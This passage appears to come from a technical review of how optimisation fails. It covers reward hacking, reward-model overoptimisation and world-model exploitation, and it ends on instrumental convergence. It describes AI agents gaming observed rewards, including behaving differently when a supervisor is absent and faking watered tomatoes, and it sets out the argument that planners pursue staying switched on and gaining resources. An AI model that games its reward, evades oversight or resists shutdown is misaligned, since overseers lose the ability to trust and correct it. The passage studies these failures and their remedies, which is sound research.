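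$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, error accounts for half of the apparent gain on average. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its average quality is only 1.8 above. Average quality still rises with the number of answers, so this kind of error makes more search less effective but not harmful.

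A second mechanism appears when the proxy tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. For example, people may prefer the longer of two ordinary answers because it explains more, and a model trained on their choices may learn to reward length. A strong search can then find answers far longer than any those people compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature involved.

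The third mechanism is omission. Suppose staff have eight hours a day, spend $x$ of them closing tickets and use the rest to check that the fixes work. Let the proxy be $x$ and the true value be $x(8-x)$, since closing tickets and checking fixes are each worth little without the other. If staff now spend two hours closing tickets, the true value is 12. A search that raises this to four hours increases the true value to 16, but one that raises it to eight hours reduces the true value to zero, because no time is left for checking.

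Measuring $x$ more accurately would not help, because the score already measures it without error. The search removes whatever takes time without adding to the score. This depends on competition for a shared resource, so it would not happen if the checks took no time away from closing tickets.

### How rare errors decide the outcome

Noise in every score does less damage under strong selection than a large error in a few scores. The table gives the average quality of the highest-scoring answer under two scoring programs, when answer quality is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The first program adds normally distributed noise, also with standard deviation one, to every score. The second is accurate except that one answer in a thousand contains a glitch that earns it an enormous score, whatever its quality.

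| N | Noise in every score | Rare glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 candidates, the program with the glitch is better than the other program. With 10,000 candidates, the search almost always finds a glitch, and the answer it selects is no better than a random one. An engineer who compared the two programs at 100 candidates would choose the one that fails at 10,000.

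Continuous distributions of error differ in a similar way. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, very large errors are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* one, the probability of an error falls slowly enough with its size that the largest error among many candidates can be far greater than any difference in their quality.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard, which is to limit the KL divergence from the original behaviour. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1, and errors are unrelated to quality. Take a policy that behaves normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise outputs something whose error exceeds a million. Its average proxy score rises by about 2,000, but its divergence is at most

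$$0.001 \times \log(10^{12}) \approx 0.028$$

By choosing rarer errors less often, a policy can raise its proxy score without limit while its divergence shrinks toward zero, but the true value does not improve at all.

When proxy scores have light tails, a policy can't raise its average score much while staying close to the original policy. Mroueh proves that if scores under the original policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy can raise the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the new policy's KL divergence from the original. A divergence of 0.028 allows a gain of at most $0.24\sigma$. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso established in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that training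 with a KL penalty can still end in reward hacking when the mismatch between proxy and true reward is heavy-tailed.

Errors that are unrelated to quality can cancel the benefit of searching, but on average they don't make the result worse than a random answer. In the ticket example, the true value falls far below its starting point because closing tickets unread both earns plan C its high score and harms the customers. A catastrophe can happen only if high scores are connected to harm in some way like this, or if the source's ordinary outputs already include catastrophes.

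Average accuracy is little help in predicting what happens when a wrong objective is optimised harder. The program with the glitch is right 99.9% of the time, so a test on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss the fault.

### When two reward functions can be hacked

Since most proxies are imperfect, it would be useful to know which imperfections are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues addressed this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $R$, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

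$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi)$$

In other words, moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The first theorem applies when the set of policies contains an *open set*. This means that for at least one policy, the set also includes every policy that differs from it slightly, for instance by taking some action 1% more often. Two reward functions are then hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Any useful proxy that is simpler than the true reward, in the sense of ignoring some of its distinctions, is therefore hackable.

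The ticket plans show why. Suppose an improved proxy gives A 20 points, and B and C 15 points each, while the true values are still 20, 15 and −200. If the system can only choose A, B or C, the tie between B and C is harmless, because the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But if the system can also choose at random, it can toss a coin between A and C. The average proxy score of that policy is 17.5, so it ranks above B, even though its average true value is −90.

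The second theorem covers finite sets of policies. Any true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently, as the 20, 15, 15 proxy does for the three plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The theorem fails if these lists, treated as points, all lie on one straight line.

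For example, the only options might be always A, always B, or an even mixture. Any reward function that prefers A to B ranks the mixture between them, and any function that prefers B reverses the order. If two functions differ and neither is constant, one must reverse the other, which makes them hackable. The correction excludes only this special case and doesn't affect the first theorem.

Neither theorem measures harm. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, whether the reversal loses a hundredth of a point or causes a disaster. The theorems also don't show whether a search will reach the reversal. The 20, 15, 15 proxy is hackable once mixtures are available, but a planner that fully optimises it chooses A, the best plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. However, the result also covers the set of policies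 within a small margin of the best achievable value, so discarding poor policies doesn't guarantee safety.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To measure how much harm a proxy causes, researchers need to know the true value of many outputs, and asking people to judge them is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This model had 6 billion parameters and served as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

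They did this in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling at run time. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta'\log d)$$

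The coefficients differ between proxies and methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The gold score therefore falls slowly as N increases past the peak. If the peak came at N = 100, the score would not return to its starting level until N reached about five million.

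Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

In one experiment, optimisation improved the answers of a language model with 6 billion parameters less than those of a model with 1.2 billion, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This result goes against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a proxy sooner, though it compares only two sizes of model.

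KL divergence is a limited measure of optimisation pressure, because the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and it peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

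The gold model is only a model of human preferences, so the experiment measures how one network's judgments diverge from another's. An answer that both networks overrate would look like a success. Normal noise alone would never lower the gold score, so at least one of the more damaging mechanisms must have contributed to the decline.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* adjust a language model to fit people's choices between answers without first training a network to score them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured the algorithms' success by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

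### Later work on reward hacking at run time

Khalaf and colleagues studied run-time selection mathematically and described four ways the true value can change as the pressure increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The ticket desk is an example of the last pattern, because the plans that close more tickets are worse even at the low end. Reward models usually show the second pattern, because they are fairly good judges of ordinary answers.

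Their main theorem is that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true value can change direction at most once as optimisation pressure rises. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true value, but this is too general. Suppose the true value is 1 for answers whose scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average then changes direction twice, rising from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falling to 0.05 at N = 40 and rising to 0.63 at N = 1,000.

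The theorem's conclusion holds if the true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Engineers who want to rely on a single safe peak should check this condition first.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a proxy that was exactly right except at the top of its range, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When only the top 5% of scores were wrong, choosing among the candidates with some randomness gave about 10% more true value than always taking the highest-scoring one, starting at around 50 candidates. They also trained realistic proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these proxies, true value rose and then fell as selection increased. Where a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best choice was not to optimise at all.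 Their method needs a sample of true values to tune the amount of selection, and these may be hard to get for the outputs that matter most.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall and reviews attempts to prevent it. Combining the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. One possible reason is that models trained on similar data share some of their mistakes.

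The amount of preference data limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A system learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and its divergence from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards may not exceed $K$. If every answer suits every prompt, its gain in true reward is at most

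$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2M)\}}$$

The first limit depends on how far the system may move, and the second on how many answers the comparisons cover. A system with only 1,000 comparisons can gain at most $3.9\sigma$, however far it moves. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit rises to only $5.2\sigma$. In practice, the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing less leaves information unused, and allowing more lets the search exploit the proxy's mistakes.

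Aouad and colleagues tested this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. But the formula is an upper limit on the gain, so it doesn't predict how much performance falls when a system optimises too hard. In real tasks, answers also resemble one another, and a model can learn about many answers by comparing two.

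Aouad and colleagues note that Marklund and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model: an agent that optimises an objective over a very large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The two results are compatible because the first limits the possible benefit of optimisation and the second concerns the possible loss.

### Language models in gridworlds

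Reward models score single answers. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models that take a series of actions. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that researchers published in 2017, into text. Each game gives the player an *observed* reward and also keeps a *hidden* score for what the designers wanted. In some games the two are the same, and in others they can come apart:

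- In Absent Supervisor, the shorter path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it.
- In Boat Race, the player earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want laps of the track, but a player can also step back and forth over one arrow.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, which raises the observed reward without watering anything.

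Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the games. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In Tomato Watering, its observed reward averaged 13.3 and its hidden score 3.4. In Boat Race, it eventually got stuck stepping between two squares. They conclude that reward hacking appears without task-specific training.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The prompts contained the grid and the available moves but left out the goal and the reward, so that the models wouldn't recognise the tests. A model given no information about a reward can't select actions to obtain it. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, as expected if they had no information about the penalty. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's behaviour earned an observed reward of 9.4,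 less than the 24.1 earned by a model that completed laps.

A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score of the four models because it misidentified the tile that switches the player off as an item to collect and walked into it.

The second part of the study gives clearer evidence about optimisation because the models did receive rewards. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. The table gives approximate scores for the two largest models in the two games where the rewards differ.

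| Game | Model size | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 | 25 | −56 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 | 40 | −63 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |

Absent Supervisor reports post-training figures for the 7-billion-parameter model from two of three runs, because the third stalled. The runs for the 14-billion-parameter model ended before training had converged.

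Before training, the observed and hidden scores were close together, so reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gap. The untrained models could barely play, and training on a flawed reward also raised their hidden scores, which reflect the designers' standard. But the observed reward greatly overstated the improvement. In the later part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, by contrast, further optimisation makes the true score fall.

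In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over an arrow. This earned them about 22 points, nearly as much as the 24.1 that another model earned by racing, so switching to racing would have gained them little. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. The models immediately found an easy way to earn reward, training reinforced that behaviour, and they never tried a full lap. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, and rewarding randomness all failed to fix this.

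Correct rewards didn't guarantee good behaviour either. In a game about reaching a goal on an island, where the observed and hidden rewards are identical, most of the trained models headed for the water. Each step carried a small penalty, so drowning early scored better than wandering until time ran out. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored close to the maximum. In another game, where the obstacles move between training and testing, reinforcement learning worked well at every model size.

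More reasoning sometimes helped. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps in Boat Race and had a hidden score of 48.4, while the related Instruct model scored −9.1. Telling the Instruct model to complete laps raised its score to 22.0, but letting it write longer answers made no difference. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 12.7 to 21.2 when its reasoning effort was increased.

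The reasoning model had apparently inferred the designers' intent from the track. It had no reward to exploit, so its success doesn't show what it would do if asked to maximise the points for crossing arrows. In Sokoban, where the hidden score penalises pushing a box somewhere it can't be moved back from, the same model scored 22.8 and the Instruct model scored 34.1.

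## Plans that exploit errors in the world model

A planner can choose badly even when its objective is exactly what its designers want, because it scores predicted outcomes instead of real ones. If the world model overrates the results of some plans, those plans score too high, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

Suppose the support desk now scores its planner on the number of problems it really solves. Working through the tickets properly would solve 20. Sending an automatic repair program to all 200 customers would solve 5, but the world model was trained on cases where the program worked on one kind of router, and it predicts 150. The planner therefore sends the program to everyone, even though its objective is correct.

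### Fireballs that only the model could put out

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

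In their first experiments, the controller found a way to move that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's hidden state, the internal memory the model uses to generate the next moment, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

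A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game, where a random policy scored 210.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

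At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect inside the model and slightly worse than random in the actual game. This gap was probably due more to a broken model than to an exploit the controller found, because the simulated monsters never fired at that temperature, whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made exploits harder to find, but too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn.

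The search for a good controller took place during training. A system that plans at run time has the same problem at every decision, because each new search favours overrated plans.

### When an imperfect model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal definition. Let $T$ be the way the environment really behaves and $T'$ the world model, and write $J_T(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $T$. The two are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

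$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

In the example, $\pi$ is working through the tickets, which scores 20 both in reality and in the model. The alternative scores 5 in reality but 150 in the model. The definition matches the one for hackable reward functions, except that the reward stays fixed and the predictions differ.

The main theorem also resembles Skalse and colleagues' result about rewards. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. If the available policies include an open set, a world model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches the true ranking, or all the policies tie in one of the two rankings.

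The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change would raise the expected reward in reality but lower it according to the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction produce two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. The model can avoid such errors only if, for every policy, the same small changes are improvements in the model and in reality. The paper proves that the model's ranking of all policies must then match the true ranking. As with rewards, discarding bad policies doesn't prevent the problem.

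Every case of model exploitation can be redescribed as reward hacking. If a faulty world model ranks a worse policy above a better one, an artificial reward in the real environment can produce the same ranking. This reward scores each action in each state by how much more often the worse policy takes it than the better policy does.

Some errors in a proxy reward can't be reproduced by any error in a world model. Suppose an agent can press either a left button forever or a right button forever. The true reward counts left presses and the proxy counts right presses, so the proxy reverses the ranking of the two options. An error in the world model couldn't reverse the ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after a press.

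The paper also shows that world models lack a guarantee that reward functions have. Apart from one special case, any finite set of policies allows a reward function that is imperfect but unhackable. The lack of a matching guarantee for world models is less alarming than it sounds, because the three policies in the paper's counterexample keep the same order under every possible world model. The guarantee fails there because no model can get the order wrong.

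### How far ahead a model is safe to use

Since a tiny reversal does little harm, the paper also defines *ε-exploitation*, in which reality and the model disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. Reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are then impossible up to a *safe horizon* of

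$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The horizon here is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is ten steps.

Take a model that never misplaces more than 1% of the probability, and suppose the designers can accept reversals worth up to one step's full reward. Then $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$, and

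$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{400}}{2} = 11$$

A model a hundred times more accurate, with $\delta = 0.0001$, has a safe horizon only about nine times as long, at 101 steps. The possible loss grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because over a longer horizon the model has more chances to be wrong and each early mistake can affect more of the later rewards.

Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy.

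This guarantee is hard to use in practice because $\delta$ is a maximum, not an average. If a model is completely wrong about one action in one state, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon drops to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A learned model may well be that wrong about something that never happened in its training data. However, actual reversals can be smaller than the formula's worst case. In the paper's two exploitable examples, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's worst-case limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

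Planning can also fail because it looks only a few steps ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner on simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each candidate plan by how close it brought the arm to a target. To remove all prediction error, they replaced the world model with the simulator. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The score caused this drop, because useful preparation, such as moving the gripper into position, can take the arm further from the target at first.

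### Longer searches and worse plans

The theorems don't show how often a real planner will find a plan that its model overrates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on three world models released by other researchers. An *adversarial example* is an input optimised until a network gives a confident wrong answer. Their example is a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. They asked whether a planner's search can cause the same kind of error in a world model.

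In Tian and colleagues' main test, called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate plans in each of 30 iterations, and ranks plans by how close their predicted end is to the goal. Most benchmarks report only whether the agent eventually succeeds, with replanning along the way. Tian and colleagues also ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every iteration, each time from the starting position, and recorded whether it worked.

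Success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. Doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout the 30 iterations, even as the true cost rose. In one example, the plan reaches the goal after 10 iterations. After 30, it ends on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicts that it reaches the goal.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven included all three world models and two search methods, the cross-entropy method and MPPI, which averages its candidates, weighted towards those with better scores. In the other six, the loss was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. Whether longer search does substantial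 harm or little to none therefore depends on the setting, and can only be determined by running the plans.

These percentages overstate how avoidable the losses were. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of them (52%). It solved different problems at different iterations, and stopping every search at the same iteration would have solved at most about 83, about 25 more than the final plans did.

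The Wall results also stem from a mismatch in the released training data, where the images show the agent moving twice as far as the stored positions do. The model learned from both and predicted that actions move the agent half as far as they really do, although its error on held-out data looked normal. The search then exploited this error by finding plans with oversized actions. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success with the same search rose to 82%, and the share of solved problems that the search lost fell from 52% to 5%.

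Plans can also fail without bad labels or oversized actions, by combining ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. This happened in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range in the training data, but the search still failed on 16% of the problems it had previously solved.

### Why the failed plans looked good

Tian and colleagues tested whether the world model's own output could show which plans were going to fail. They tried several scores on problems that the planner had solved at least once, and measured how often each score picked out the failed plan from a random pair of one failure and one success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

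The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on the cube task. The search had already minimised this cost for every plan it kept, so good and bad plans ended up with similar values. A second score measured how far the predicted final state was from anything in the training data, on the assumption that a wrong prediction would look unusual. It did no better than guessing. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as a real image is. The search looks for plans that the model predicts will end at the goal, so the predicted final state looks like a real image of the goal whether or not the plan gets there.

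A different kind of planner gave a similar result. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied one that improves its plans by gradient descent, adjusting the actions a little at a time to reduce the predicted cost. Write $c(a)$ for the true cost of actions $a$, and $e(a)$ for the amount by which the model underestimates it. The predicted cost is then $c(a) - e(a)$, and each step moves the actions in the direction

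$$\nabla e(a) - \nabla c(a)$$

The part with $c$ improves the plan, and the part with $e$ increases the model's error. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90 steps, so the extra search was mostly wasted rather than harmful. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and true errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

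Liu and colleagues then gave the same model eight plans at a time and checked whether the plan it ranked highest was the best. When the plans came from the gradient search, this was true 12.0% of the time, about the same as chance (12.5%). When they were action sequences from the training data, it was true 27.0% of the time. The model's rankings were useful until the search had selected plans that exploited its errors. The search may also have made its plans so similar that there was little to distinguish them, which could explain part of the difference.

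### Comparing the remedies

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on Wall with a single search and no replanning, so their results are directly comparable.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Keep each action within the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five world models | 61% |
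| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the labels and train the model further | 82% |

**Replanning** after each step doesn't stop the search from choosing an overrated plan, but the agent carries out less of that plan before observing the world again. In the robot-arm tasks of Alrasheed and colleagues, replanning from real observations raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner looked five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it looked thirty steps ahead. On the cube task, Tian and colleagues measured 64% success without replanning and 70% with it. Wall reached 88%, but its standard replanning procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse.

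**Ensembles** try to detect where the model is guessing. Engineers train several world models on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the system then replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) proved that a policy trained this way does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where $u$ is small, provided that $u$ is a valid estimate of the model's error. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the method for real robots.

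The condition matters because models that share training data can share mistakes. If all five models on Wall learned from the same faulty positions, they could agree on a wrong prediction, which may be why the ensemble reached only 61%. The penalty also makes the system more conservative. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the reward inside the model and the reward in a simulator, but also lowered the reward inside the model.

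*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for averaging over the ensemble instead of planning for the worst case. Suppose four models predict that a plan will earn 10 and the fifth predicts a loss of 20. The average is 4, so a planner that averages chooses the plan over doing nothing, whereas a worst-case planner rejects it. Averaging gives up less reward, and an overestimate by only one model does little to raise a plan's score. But averaging is a poor guide if the fifth model is right and the loss is permanent.

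Errors that come from rounding have an unusual remedy, which is to round randomly. Engineers often store a world model's numbers with low precision to make it faster. Ordinary rounding then gives a plan the same error at every iteration, so the search can converge on plans that the error makes look better than they are. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) reports that whether the planner fails depends more on this persistence than on the size of the error. Its method makes a new random draw at each iteration and uses that draw for all the candidate plans. This doesn't remove errors that the model learned in training, because those stay the same at every iteration.

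**Staying near the training data** limits the search to plans that the model is likely to predict well. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a network trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories. Such a network changes unfamiliar trajectories more than familiar ones, so it can steer the search back toward the data. This improved planning with both gradient-based and gradient-free search methods.

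Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded behaviour to propose plans for reaching a goal, and used the world model mainly to choose between them. In the maze, a single proposal succeeded 44.7% of the time, and choosing among many proposals raised this to 78.7%. Five short gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised it to 89.1% with fewer proposals. The original gradient planner succeeded 67.6% of the time and used 26 times as much computation.

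Using a world model to choose among proposed actions only works if at least one of the proposals is good. Alrasheed and colleagues let a world model choose among eight actions proposed by a robot policy, which raised the success rate from 65% to 77% on the main tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model.

**The round-trip check** tests whether a plan's actions can be recovered from the states the world model predicts for them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, the world model predicts states from the plan's actions, and the small network infers actions from those predicted states. The planner penalises the plan if the two sets of actions don't match, as happens when the plan specifies a much larger movement than the predicted states show.

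The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions. Many sequences of five lead to the same place (three steps right and one left, or just two right), so the states before and after don't determine the individual actions. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five actions. A version that tried to recover each action reached 64% on Wall.

The check raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. But with 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall fell to 65% even with the check, so a long enough search still finds bad plans that the check misses. The check can also harm a planner that was working well. In one combination that had lost only 6% of its solved problems, success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend running the plans first and using the check only where the search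 is losing solved problems.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Model exploitation and a wrong objective can lead to the same choice. Whenever a faulty model reverses a planner's ranking of two plans, a wrong reward could explain the reversal too, so you can't tell from the choice alone which is responsible. You usually can by comparing the outcome with the planner's prediction. When the support desk's planner closed 200 tickets unread, the tickets closed as predicted but the managers were disappointed, which points to a wrong objective. When it sends out the repair program, it predicts 150 solved problems and gets 5. That plan fails even by the planner's own objective, so the fault is in the model.

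For this reason, model exploitation mostly looks like incompetence, as when the agent ends up behind the wall or the robot drops the cube. The failure also produces the data needed to correct it, because the planner has tried the action that its model got wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested repeating this cycle of acting and retraining for harder tasks. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, warns that exploitation is especially dangerous for systems that learn from a fixed dataset, since they can't collect this data. The data would not correct a flawed objective, such as the score that made closing unread tickets look good.

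Replanning does not protect against a first action that does irreversible harm. If the repair program permanently disables the other 195 routers, the planner can observe the damage, update its model and plan again, but the customers still have no connection.

The worst case behind the safe-horizon formula has the same structure. At every step, an action modelled as safe has a small chance of trapping the agent permanently in a state where it earns no more reward. With a 1% chance per step and an effective horizon of 11 steps, the expected loss is one step's reward. This is an average over many runs with no loss and a few in which the agent loses all its remaining reward.

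A world model is also likely to be least reliable about accidents like these, which are rare in training data. If that data includes no router failures, the model may predict that the repair program is harmless, and even a planner with a good objective will have no reason to try it on one router first.

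## Subgoals that serve many different objectives

The harms described so far depend on the details of a planner's objective or world model, so they are hard to predict without knowing them. But some subgoals would help with almost any objective. Staying switched on is one, because a planner can't close tickets, win games or cure diseases after someone switches it off. If many objectives lead to the same subgoals, we can predict part of a planner's behaviour without knowing its objective.

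The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. It is now called *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental subgoal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these subgoals as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, getting better technology and gaining more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a short version of the argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

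For a planner, the argument needs four premises:

1. The objective depends on results far enough ahead for preparation to pay off.
2. The world model correctly predicts how a shutdown or a lack of resources would affect those results.
3. Continued operation or more resources would raise the score.
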